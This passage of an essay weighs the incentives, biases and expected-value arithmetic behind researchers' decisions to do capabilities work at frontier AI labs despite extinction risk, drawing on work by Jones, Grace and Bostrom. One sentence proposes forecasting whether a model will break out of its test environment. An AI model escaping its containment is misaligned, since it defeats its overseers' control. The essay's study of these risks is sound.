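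The bias may also affect beliefs other than P(doom). P(doom) only sets a limit on *p*, so someone who wants the job can admit a frightening figure and still feel comfortable if they believe that their own work adds little to the danger, or that their employer is more careful than its rivals. These beliefs are just as hard to test as P(doom). A high P(doom) therefore does not prove that a person has reasoned without bias.

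### Carlsmith's equity

Carlsmith is a good example because he had studied the risks from advanced AI for years before he took the job at Anthropic. His estimate of the risk evidently stayed in double digits after the offer. He also wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that no developer, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for building AI far smarter than people.

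When a reader asked Carlsmith how he could be comfortable accepting equity, he distinguished two problems. Equity can bias someone's judgement, for instance about whether a model is safe to release. It can also give someone whose judgement is clear a reason to do the wrong thing, because the company leaving the AI race might be best for the world but ruinous for its shareholders. Refusing the equity would only partly solve these problems, because an employee who annoys the company can also lose a cash salary. He planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to quit or to see the shares fall, and to give up the equity if he later decided he should.

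Another Anthropic employee replied that equity hardly affected his decisions. When he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, he did not notice the value of his shares influencing him. He thought that his friends, his secure and prestigious job, and his wish not to hurt people's feelings biased him much more. A critic answered that people are often unaware of what influences them. The lawsuit experiments support the critic, since the participants were trying to guess accurately and presumably did not notice their bias.

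Being open about a bias may not remove it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reported that telling participants about self-serving bias did little on its own, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the share of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%. Carlsmith did more of this than most employees. He published a long account of the reasons against his own decision, including the argument that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race. He still took the job and, for the time being, the equity, so readers cannot tell whether he weighed those reasons correctly.

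### The same accusation in reverse

People at the labs can reply that safety advocates also have incentives to believe what they do. Safety organisations depend on donors who believe AI is dangerous, and their staff could lose their jobs if everyone stopped believing it. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for many years, and he and Yudkowsky have a book to sell. Their friends and colleagues mostly share their fears, so they would also suffer socially if they changed their minds.

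Money may even encourage alarm inside the labs. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that around 2015 executives could raise tens of millions of dollars by describing AI as a threat to the world. Many people now suspect that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Coxon insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", and because he was leaving his company, he had less reason than most to promote it. Still, a lab salary may not always lower a person's stated P(doom).

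The reply is fair in principle, but the sums of money are very different. A researcher at the UK AI Security Institute who stopped worrying could earn several times as much at an AI lab, if they had the skills it wanted, so they have a financial reason to become less alarmed. The accusation is more serious for the head of a safety charity, whose job depends directly on the cause, and for someone whose expertise would be worthless if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

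Disbelief is also common among people whom the frontier labs don't pay, so a lab salary isn't necessary for it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, now works at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. She told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable and that predictions of extinction often aren't. Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and also has a doctorate in microbiology, argued that a virus designed by AI would more likely fail than kill everyone, because turning a design into a working organism is so difficult.

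Having a motive to believe something doesn't make it false. In the mid-twentieth century, the statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker, argued that the link between cigarettes and lung cancer did not prove that smoking caused the disease, since some gene might cause both the habit and the cancer. He had a personal reason to hope so, but research on smoking showed that he was wrong, and the fact that he smoked was not evidence about what causes cancer.

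### Telling bias from sincere disagreement

If a survey found that capabilities engineers gave a much lower P(doom) than safety researchers, that alone wouldn't show that pay had changed anyone's mind, because worried people would avoid capabilities work anyway. This kind of selection can produce very large differences even when no money is involved. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave extinction or severe disempowerment a mean probability of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap largely to who chose to attend, along with differences in wording and date.

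A better test would survey the same AI researchers before they apply for jobs and again a year after some of them have joined a lab. If pay or colleagues shape beliefs, those who joined should lower their estimates of the risk compared with similar people who didn't. Asking researchers how much their own work matters and whether their employer should ever stop would be at least as useful as asking for their P(doom), since bias may be strongest on those questions.

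A researcher could use Anthropic's share price to separate the effect of money from the effect of colleagues. Early equity grants grew much more than later ones, so two people on the same team could have gained very different amounts for reasons unrelated to new evidence about AI. If equity distorts judgement, the person who gained more should have become less willing to support a costly pause. The researcher would have to compare changes in opinion rather than current opinions, because people who joined early may have been more committed to safety from the start.

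Knowing what people at AI companies think privately would help to distinguish self-deception from ordinary public relations. Coxon said that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If that is common, these executives can be accused of hiding their fear, but not of fooling themselves. Motivated reasoning would leave people calm in private too. Comparing an anonymous survey of lab staff with the companies' public statements could show which is happening.

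One way to test lab staff for bias is to score their forecasts of smaller things, such as whether a model will break out of its test environment within a year, since nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to be useful. If staff repeatedly erred in the direction that suited their employer, and erred more than outsiders with the same information, that would be good evidence of bias. If they did as well as outsiders or better, critics would have less reason to dismiss their lack of alarm, though someone can be right about next year's models and still deceive themselves about the risk of extinction.

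Yudkowsky and Soares observe that engineers now often justify their work by saying that China would otherwise build the technology first, a reason they did not give when OpenAI began. Engineers who adopted this reason after taking the job cannot have taken the job because of it. They may still be sincere, because the competition has changed since 2015 and people can find new reasons to continue. One could ask them whether they would stop if China agreed to a verified halt. Those who would stop probably mean what they say, while those who immediately offer another reason to carry on probably took the job for something else.

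## Would someone who cares moderately about others take the capabilities job?

Suppose a researcher has weighed the evidence fairly and concluded that AI could kill everyone. Would they have to be unusually selfish to take the capabilities job anyway? Most people are *moderate altruists*, who care about strangers, but much less than about themselves and those close to them. If a moderate altruist would take the job, the choice needs no special explanation. Otherwise, the people who take it either care less about others than most people do or have made a mistake.

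Answering the question means comparing a salary with a small change in the risk of death. Economists have a standard way to do this.

### What a small risk of death is worth

If 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this $10 million the *value of a statistical life*, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. It describes how people trade money against small risks, such as when they buy a safer car or ask for higher wages to do dangerous work, not how much they would accept in exchange for certain death.

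Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a round $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year of US GDP per person.

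### One researcher's sum

The 2023 EA Forum post that set out the ordinary incentives view applied this method to a career. Its imaginary researcher sees a 5% chance that their safety work will cut P(doom) by 5%, and values their own life at $6.5 million. To someone who cares only about their own survival, the work is worth

5% × 5% × $6.5 million = $16,250.

This researcher can spend the next five years doing safety work as a graduate student on $35,000 a year or working as a software engineer on $123,000 a year. Choosing the safety work costs $440,000 in lost pay, about 27 times what the safety work is worth to them.

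The post then adds other people, using Dunbar's number, an estimate that humans can maintain social ties with only about 150 others. If the researcher values each of those 150 lives at a tenth of their own, the group counts for 15 lives and the safety work is worth $243,750. Adding the researcher's own life brings the total to $260,000, but the engineering job still comes out ahead.

Fairly small changes can reverse this result. At the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million, the same researcher would value the safety work at $568,000 and should give up the $440,000. According to the post, AI researchers, who earn more than most people, may value their own survival at five times the average. That also makes safety work the better choice.

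A bigger problem is that "cut P(doom) by 5%" is ambiguous. It can mean five percentage points, for example from 20% to 15%, which fits the post's arithmetic. It can also mean 5% of the existing risk, which would take P(doom) only from 20% to 19% and make every figure five times smaller.

| Value of a statistical life | Meaning of "5%", if P(doom) is 20% | Worth to the researcher, own life only | Worth with 150 acquaintances |
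|---|---|---|---|
| $6.5 million | 20% to 15% | $16,250 | $260,000 |
| $14.2 million | 20% to 15% | $35,500 | $568,000 |
| $6.5 million | 20% to 19% | $3,250 | $52,000 |
| $14.2 million | 20% to 19% | $7,100 | $113,600 |

Under either meaning, the researcher has extraordinary influence. A 5% chance of removing five percentage points is an expected cut of 0.25 points, or 1 in 400. If researchers' contributions added up, 80 such people would eliminate a 20% risk. AI safety has employed more people than that for years, and hardly anyone in the field thinks the problem is solved.

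The pay figures are also out of date for anyone who could work at a frontier lab. Five years of OpenAI's average stock pay come to $7.5 million, 13 times the largest sum in the table. A researcher who gave that up for a safety job outside the labs would need much stronger reasons than the graduate student in the forum post. But a researcher who can move to safety work inside the same lab may lose almost nothing, so even a very small effect on the risk could justify the move.

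### The cost of saving one expected life

A different test is to ask how cheaply the researcher's sacrifice saves lives. Someone who has a 1% chance of saving 100 people saves one *expected life*. With about 8 billion people alive,

cost per expected life = pay forgone ÷ (8 billion × cut in the probability of extinction).

The cut here is *p*, the difference between taking the alternative and taking the capabilities job. It therefore includes any harm the person avoids doing as well as any good they do. For a researcher who gives up $7.5 million, the formula gives these results:

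| Cut in the probability of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 (the forum post's assumption) | 20 million | $0.38 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | about $940 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | about $9,400 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | about $94,000 |

Charities that prevent deaths in poor countries are a natural comparison. GiveWell (2021), which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, estimates that saving a life costs about $3,500 through vitamin A supplements, $4,000 through malaria medicine, $4,500 through small payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their children, and $5,500 through mosquito nets. It last updated these estimates in November 2025.

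By this standard, giving up $7.5 million to do safety work saves as many lives as donating the money if the work cuts the risk by roughly one in 4 to 6 million, depending on the charity. It is a bargain at one in a million and poor value at one in 100 million. Below the break-even point, the researcher would save more lives by taking the capabilities job and giving away all the extra pay, if the job itself did no harm. Counting lives rather than years of life slightly favours safety work, because a small child saved from malaria usually has more years ahead than the average person now alive.

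Nobody knows which row of the table describes a typical researcher. Suppose that 10,000 more safety researchers would lower the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, and that each contributed equally. Each researcher would then lower it by 1 in 100,000, at a cost of about $94 per expected life saved. If together they lowered it by only a hundredth of a percentage point, each would lower it by 1 in 100 million, and the cost would be $94,000. Informed people could defend either assumption.

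An equal share probably overstates what a newcomer would add. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell, the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity it recommends, spends its first $1 million on nets where malaria is worst and saves a life for every $5,000. Its next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria, where saving a life costs $8,000. Safety research may work the same way, with the most able people already working on the most promising questions.

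*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, an essay on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), runs into this difficulty with donations. It starts from an old 80,000 Hours estimate that an extra $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. If the spending lasts 30 years and the total risk is 10%, saving an expected life costs $375, far less than GiveWell's charities need to save one. But a commenter guessed that donors would spend at least tens of billions on these risks in the coming decades, and that returns at that point would be 10 to 100 times lower, which would raise the cost to between $3,750 and $37,500.

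Even at one in a million, the researcher who refuses the sacrifice has not shown unusual selfishness. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* counts a little more than 35,000 donors, a tiny fraction of the people who could afford to save a life at its prices. Many others give elsewhere, but few people with ordinary incomes or wealth give enough to make a real sacrifice. A researcher who declines to save expected lives at $940 each is doing on a larger scale what most comfortable people do every year. Unlike someone who ignores an appeal for mosquito nets, though, the researcher may be adding to the danger.

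On the other hand, very little altruism would be enough to justify the sacrifice. Someone who values their own life at $14.2 million and a stranger's at $940 values the stranger at about one fifteen-thousandth of themselves. Anyone who cared that much about every stranger would take the safety job if they believed it would cut the risk by one in a million. The researcher in the forum post seems much kinder, valuing each of 150 acquaintances at a tenth of the researcher's own life, but this concern leaves out nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would kill.

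### Caring about billions of people

People tend to value saving many lives only a little more than saving a few, which psychologists call *scope insensitivity*. This is a more realistic description of most people than assuming they care about exactly 150 others and nobody else.

*Beyond ordinal scales* describes the classic example, a study by Desvousges and colleagues in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 migratory birds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. *Frozen by stress* cites an experiment by Hsee and Rottenstreich in which participants said they would donate about as much to save one panda as to save four, when the pandas appeared in a way that stirred their feelings.

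Studies of human victims have found similar results. *Compassion Fade* summarises work by Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, who found that people valued saving a life less when it was part of a larger tragedy. *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* reports a related pattern in the brain, and weaker responses to deaths in foreign countries. Thinking about death may make the problem worse. *Frozen by stress* cites a finding by Huang, Huang and Jiang that reminders of death made people less sensitive to scope, so a researcher who dwells on extinction may not come to feel its size.

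Suppose someone would pay $5,000 to save one stranger for certain, which is more than most people give. How much they value the lives of all 8 billion strangers depends on how their concern grows with the number of people.

| How concern grows with the number of lives | Value of saving 8 billion strangers | Value of a one-in-a-million cut in the risk |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number | $40 trillion | $40 million |
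| With the square root of the number | about $447 million | about $447 |
| Not at all beyond the first life | $5,000 | half a cent |

The person in the top row should gladly give up $7.5 million, while the person in the middle row would not give up a day's pay at a frontier lab. All three people are equally kind to a single stranger, and their friends might notice no difference between them.

The value someone places on a cut in risk also depends on how they picture it. A one-in-a-million cut saves 8,000 expected lives. If the person in the middle row pictured this as saving 8,000 people for certain, they would value it at about $447,000, a thousand times more than if they pictured a tiny chance of saving everyone. That would still not cover $7.5 million, but it would cover the forum post's $440,000.

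Selfishness has a smaller effect. Someone who cared ten times as much about each stranger would give up ten times as much pay, but the plausible values of *p* in the earlier table span a 250,000-fold range, from 1 in 400 to 1 in 100 million. How concern grows with the number of people at risk changes the answer even more. Two researchers who choose differently may therefore care equally about each stranger but disagree about how much one career can achieve, or about whether a billion deaths are a thousand times worse than a million.

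It is less clear whether scope insensitivity belongs to a person's values or distorts them. Even after long reflection, most people would defend caring more about their own children than about strangers, but hardly anyone would argue that 200,000 dead birds matter no more than 2,000. If capabilities researchers would be embarrassed to see that they had neglected the number of people at stake in the same way, their choice looks partly like a mistake, which supports the short-sightedness explanation. But the mistake is too common to set them apart from people in other jobs, so that part of the ordinary incentives explanation survives. *Beyond ordinal scales* notes that the strength of the effect is disputed, so no single row of the table describes the typical person.

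### How people with normal values can add to the risk

*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2022) considers people who would increase the danger, rather than those choosing whether to help reduce it. Grace argues that even someone who cares unusually much about humanity's future may have reason to build or use a dangerous AI system, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

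One of her examples is a person who needs a lawyer and can pay $100 for an AI system or $10,000 for a human. The person believes that relying on such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, and cares about this. But a single case makes almost no difference, so they choose the AI system and save $9,900.

The stakes are much higher in her other example. Someone must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet built or try to call the project off. They believe models will become an existential threat at some size, but they don't know which, and they think there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. Calling off the project would severely damage their career.

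Let *C* be the value of the career to this person and *H* the value they place on humanity's future. If stopping would cost them the whole career, they should stop only if

1% × *H* > *C*,

which means that they must value humanity's future at more than 100 times their career. Grace's character values it a lot, but at less than ten times the career. By their own values, deploying the model risks an expected loss of less than a tenth of a career, and stopping would cost a whole one.

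One hundred times a career worth $7.5 million is $750 million, or about 53 lives at $14.2 million each. A person who valued humanity at less than 53 lives like their own would deploy the model. The forum post's researcher would do so, because they value themselves and 150 acquaintances at 16 such lives in total. But someone who valued every living person at only one ten-millionth of themselves would not, because 8 billion people would then count for 800 lives. The decision again depends on scope insensitivity, that is, on whether a person's concern grows with the number of people affected.

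The threshold depends on how much of their career the person would lose by stopping. If they would lose only a tenth of it, they should stop once they value humanity's future at more than ten times their career. The threshold is higher if others are likely to go ahead anyway. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival will soon deploy an equally dangerous model. Calling off the project then removes only a tenth of the 1% risk, and the threshold for someone who would lose their whole career rises from 100 careers to 1,000. Grace calls this a coordination problem. If everyone believes that others will go ahead, even people who would stop if the decision were theirs alone have a reason to continue.

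Her argument explains how people can make such choices but does not justify them. Many people would be horrified if someone accepted a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people to protect a career, even if that person cared about strangers as much as most people do. The example also gives one person far more power than most lab employees have, so it fits a chief executive or the head of a major project better than an engineer who improves one part of the training process.

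One of Grace's reasons for thinking such situations are common is weaker now than when she gave it in 2022. She wrote that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come at least decades after the decisions that caused it, which makes it easier to ignore, but some people at the labs now talk about a decade or less. Her other reasons still hold. People value immediate benefits to themselves far more than later benefits to strangers, and many say they don't care about humanity's long-run existence for its own sake.

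### Why everyone together would choose differently

Economists who ask what society should do about AI risk reach a very different answer from the one an individual researcher may reach, and this difference makes it a collective action problem.

Jones treats society as a single decision-maker who cares only about people now alive. In his simplest calculation, the ratio of spending on AI risk to spending on everything else should equal three numbers multiplied together. One is how strongly the risk responds to spending, which he takes to be at least 0.01 (1% more spending removes 0.01% of the risk). Another is the risk itself, at 1%. The last is the value of an average American's remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption. The result is

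0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so it could make sense to spend almost 2% of national income on reducing the risk, without any concern for future generations. In the full version of his model, the best share under his central assumptions is 15.8%.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk from AI an ideal planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept. Even if advanced AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, the planner would accept a one-off extinction risk only if it were below 0.28%. The median estimate among AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey is 10%, about 36 times as high, though it also covers permanent loss of control. If nobody could stop AI development, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid the danger, even using AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates.

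These results don't imply that an individual should make the sacrifice alone. Suppose that 340 million Americans could cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point if each paid $1,000. At $10 million per life, the cut would be worth $10,000 to each of them, so a law that made everyone pay would leave them all better off. But someone who paid $1,000 when nobody else did would buy only one part in 340 million of the cut. That would be worth about three-thousandths of a cent to them, so even someone who wanted the law could sensibly keep the money.

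Researchers face the same problem with their careers. If they all refused dangerous work, each would lose a salary but live in a much safer world, whereas a researcher who refuses alone loses the salary and is almost no safer. Refusing alone is more worthwhile for a researcher who cares about strangers, because it also protects them, but the added safety makes up for the lost salary only if the researcher cares about a very large number of people.

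Countries can have the same incentives. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) compares AI with asteroids. A country that learns to deflect asteroids protects everyone else too, and the United States and Europe pay for nearly all of that work. She warns that other countries could also leave rich ones to pay for research on AI alignment. Worse, if rich countries slowed their own AI development, others might speed up to take the profits.

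### How far to trust the arithmetic

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small, ordinary risks, and it doesn't apply well to large ones. At $14.2 million per life, removing a 20% risk of death would be worth $2.84 million, which most people don't have. The same problem appears in Jones's model, where a quick approximation suggests spending 40% of national income under his central assumptions. The full solution gives 15.8%, because each extra dollar is harder to give up as people have less money left.

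Writers also disagree about how to value a life when the risk to it is tiny. The American judge Richard Posner, writing about the chance that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet, valued each life at only $50,000 because the probability was so small. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of that danger, argues that a life does not lose value because the threat to it is unlikely. The dispute hardly matters for a researcher's own survival, because a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of death is worth $14.20 at the official value and five cents at Posner's, and both are too little to make anyone give up a lab salary.

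Adding up lives may be a poor way to value extinction. Chevalier points out that the usual safety decisions never involve the death of everyone, and she uses spending on asteroid defence to estimate what people pay to reduce that risk. By her rough estimate, the United States spent $3 billion to cut the ten-year risk to its population by 1.2 in 100,000, or about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the value Jones would use. Yet 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey said asteroid defence should be the space agency's highest priority. Either the public thinks extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths, or it finds such small probabilities hard to judge. Many people would say that extinction is worse than the sum because it would also prevent all future generations. Counting those generations would make safety work look like much better value.

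A more basic objection is that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes is a doubtful way to decide what to do. In Pascal's Wager, a small chance of infinite reward is enough to make belief in God the best bet. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* asked whether the case for work on existential risk is the same kind of argument. A one-in-a-million chance isn't absurdly small, since people take such chances seriously when they regulate drinking water or aircraft, but nobody can measure the chance in this case. The essay reasonably answers that some actions must have tiny effects, such as one day's work by an average safety researcher. But someone who knows that an effect is tiny still can't tell whether the chance is one in a million or one in 100 million, and the choice depends on that difference.

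Even well-tested charities have uncertain results. In *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs*, GiveWell bases its estimate for vitamin A on 11 large randomised trials, but still puts the cost of saving a life anywhere from $1,000 to $8,500, depending on the location. GiveWell calls its figures "extremely rough" and does not recommend grants based on them alone. Nobody can run a trial to measure the effect of hiring another AI safety researcher on the world.

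A safety researcher may not know whether their work helps or harms. A comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes the worry that warnings about AI helped to inspire DeepMind and OpenAI and so sped up the technology. Suppose a safety career has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then one in 10 million, and each expected life saved costs about $9,400 instead of $940. This kind of doubt can therefore make donating to GiveWell's charities the better choice.

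Few people do any of these sums before accepting a job. They think about the salary, the work, their future colleagues and whether their partner wants to move, so the sums can't explain why a particular engineer joined a lab. But because someone who cares moderately about others might also join after doing the sums, critics can't infer unusual selfishness from the choice alone.

It also gives critics a better question to ask, which is how much difference lab employees think one career makes. Employees who say they are reshaping the world economy can't easily claim that one career makes no difference to the risk of extinction. If they think their work could bring powerful AI appreciably closer, and that its arrival is dangerous, then by their own account *p* may be large enough that even slight concern for each stranger would outweigh the pay.

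## Is the choice short-sighted even for someone who cares only about themselves?

Someone who placed no value on other people's lives would weigh the pay only against the risk to their own survival, and would take the capabilities job when *b* > *p* × *s*. Some critics of the labs think this risk alone should make them refuse, because an AI that kills everyone also kills the people who built it. In their view, the builders are harming themselves as well as others, unlike a factory owner who profits by polluting a distant river. These critics blame ignorance of the danger, or muddled thinking about new kinds of risk, rather than a conflict between private interest and the common good.

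### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The critics are answering a common defence of the labs, which compares the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma. In the dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for betraying the other. Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does. But if both betray, both spend longer in prison than if both had kept silent.

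*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, applies the comparison to the race to build AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A 2023 TIME essay described the fear behind such comparisons, that if a careful lab pauses, a more reckless one may end up in charge of everyone's future.

Whether the comparison is right depends on what the players stand to lose. Suppose two lab leaders care only about themselves. Each gains 10 points by winning the race, loses 10 if the other wins, and loses 90 by dying. If both build the AI, each has an even chance of winning. The AI is equally likely to kill everyone whether one or both build it.

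| What the two leaders do | First leader's result if the chance of death is 5% | First leader's result if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first builds | +5 | −10 |
| Only the second builds | −14 | −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |

If the chance of death is 5%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. The first leader does better by building, whether or not the second builds, but both would be better off if neither built than if both did.

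If the chance is 20%, building alone is worse than not building, so a leader who trusts the other leader to stop will stop too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who chase rabbits alone if they doubt each other.

The point where one game turns into the other is easy to find. If *q* is the chance of death, *W* the value of winning and *V* the value of one's own life, building alone is worth (1 − *q*) × *W* − *q* × *V*. This falls to zero when

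q = W ÷ (W + V),

which is 10% in the example. A leader who valued winning as much as living would have a threshold of 50%, and one who valued living 99 times as much would have a threshold of 1%.

The critics are therefore right that, if the danger is great enough, nobody gains by cheating on an agreement to stop. But a leader who expects the rival to continue still does better by building (−18 points instead of −26), because the danger exists either way and losing the race makes things worse. Racing can therefore make sense for each leader even when it is terrible for both. Their mistake, if they are making one, is not trying hard enough to stop together.

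### What one engineer risks

An engineer has much less at stake in the decision than a lab leader, because one engineer's work hardly changes the chance that everyone dies. If the capabilities job raised the engineer's own risk of death by one in a million, the added risk would be equivalent to losing $6.50, using the $6.5 million value of a statistical life from the 2023 EA Forum post.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. The second column below uses the post's suggestion that AI researchers may value their own survival at five times the average.

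| Risk the job adds | Cost to the engineer at $6.5 million | Cost at $32.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $6.50 | $32.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $650 | $3,250 |
| 1 in 100 | $65,000 | $325,000 |

OpenAI's average stock pay of $1.5 million a year exceeds every figure in the table. The last row is the least reliable, because the value of a statistical life doesn't apply well to large risks, but hardly any engineer adds one percentage point to the risk of human extinction. For nearly all of them, choosing capabilities work isn't short-sighted, even if they care only about themselves.

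Capabilities work may serve researchers' own interests even when they are considered as a group. Suppose that 10,000 of them each earn $1 million more than they would elsewhere, and that each adds 1 in 100,000 to everyone's risk of death. Together they raise that risk by ten percentage points. At $6.5 million per life, the added risk is equivalent to a loss of $650,000 for each researcher, which is less than the extra pay. Billions of other people bear the same risk without receiving the money.

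At the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million for a statistical life, the combined risk from all 10,000 researchers' work costs each of them $1.42 million, so they would all be better off if none took the job. But each researcher's own contribution to the risk costs them only $142, so each still gains by taking it. The researchers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, even if the lab leaders face a stag hunt.

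### The people who could stop

The charge of short-sightedness is much stronger against the people who run the labs. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI have all said that AI could be catastrophic. They are rich, famous and used to getting difficult things done. If the four of them agreed to stop capabilities work, they could probably persuade many of the other people they needed, and hire experts to work out how to check that everyone had complied. China's leaders would also have to agree, but an AI that killed everyone would kill them too, and they want things from other countries that could be part of a deal. It is not obvious that such an agreement is impossible.

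Part of the answer is that lab leaders don't fully control their companies. Altman and Amodei depend on investors who expect progress, and Hassabis works for Google. A chief executive who stopped might soon be replaced. Musk owns more of his companies, but he also needs capital from people who expect growth. Selection may also play a part, since people rarely get to run a frontier lab unless they are exceptionally determined to push ahead and confident that they will win.

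These obstacles help explain why an agreement would be hard to reach, but they are weaker reasons not to try. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth $65,000 to a person who valued their life at $6.5 million. It should be worth far more to a billionaire, who has plenty of money but no more years to live than anyone else. A selfish leader who believed the risk was 10% or more, and thought serious negotiation had a reasonable chance of lowering it, should spend a great deal of time negotiating.

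### How much danger wealth is worth

A selfish leader might still want to build the AI if success would bring enough wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster economic growth. He considers a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, but with his figures the same equation describes one selfish person who discounts the future by 1% a year. That person doesn't care whether a 10% risk of death comes from human extinction or from a disease.

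In the simplest version of Jones's model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. At a yearly risk of 1%, running the AI for another year brings an expected loss equivalent to 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption and a gain of 10%, so it is worth doing. At 2%, the expected loss is 12%, so it is best to stop at once. Jones made up these two risks to show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

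The answer also depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with γ (gamma), and a higher γ means each further dollar adds less. At a 1% yearly risk of extinction, a person with a γ of 1 would run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of dying out with everyone else. A person with a γ of 2 would stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance.

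In a fuller version, the AI may also lengthen people's lives, and the risk comes all at once when they start using it. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | Infinite wealth, same lifespan | 10% growth, life expectancy doubled to 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of death when γ is 2 or 3. When γ is 2, Jones's measure of welfare is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is a person's consumption as a multiple of the American average. An average person scores 6 and an infinitely rich one scores 7. Ignoring ordinary growth, the average person should therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of immediate death in exchange for infinite wealth. Someone who already consumes ten times the average, or $400,000 a year, should accept at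 most a 1.4% chance, and someone who consumes 100 times the average should accept at most 0.14%.

By this measure, rich lab leaders who risk their lives for more money are choosing badly. The risk could make sense for them only if they wanted something else, such as glory, power or a much longer life.

The longer lifespan makes such a difference in Jones's table because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra dollars. His calculation omits the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends the model to allow a pause. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

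### Living long enough to benefit

The best selfish argument for building AI quickly is that everyone now alive will otherwise die. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares developing AI to risky surgery for a heart condition that will kill the patient if left untreated, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

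His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 more years to live. If nobody aged and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With *x* as the chance that the AI kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If the AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

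A sensible person might not accept a risk as high as the 97% limit. Bostrom points out that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. People may also care less about years far in the future. If they discount future years by 3% a year, the limit falls to about 44% under Bostrom's assumptions.

Waiting can be better than either extreme because safety research may reduce the danger in the meantime. The table lists some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a person who discounts the future at 3%.

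| Yearly fall in the risk from safety work | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, someone who wanted only to live as long as possible should wait 2.6 years and then accept a risk of about 15%. That risk is far higher than most people would consider responsible, but even this person should support a pause. Bostrom prefers developing the technology quickly and then possibly pausing before its full release, when researchers can study the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

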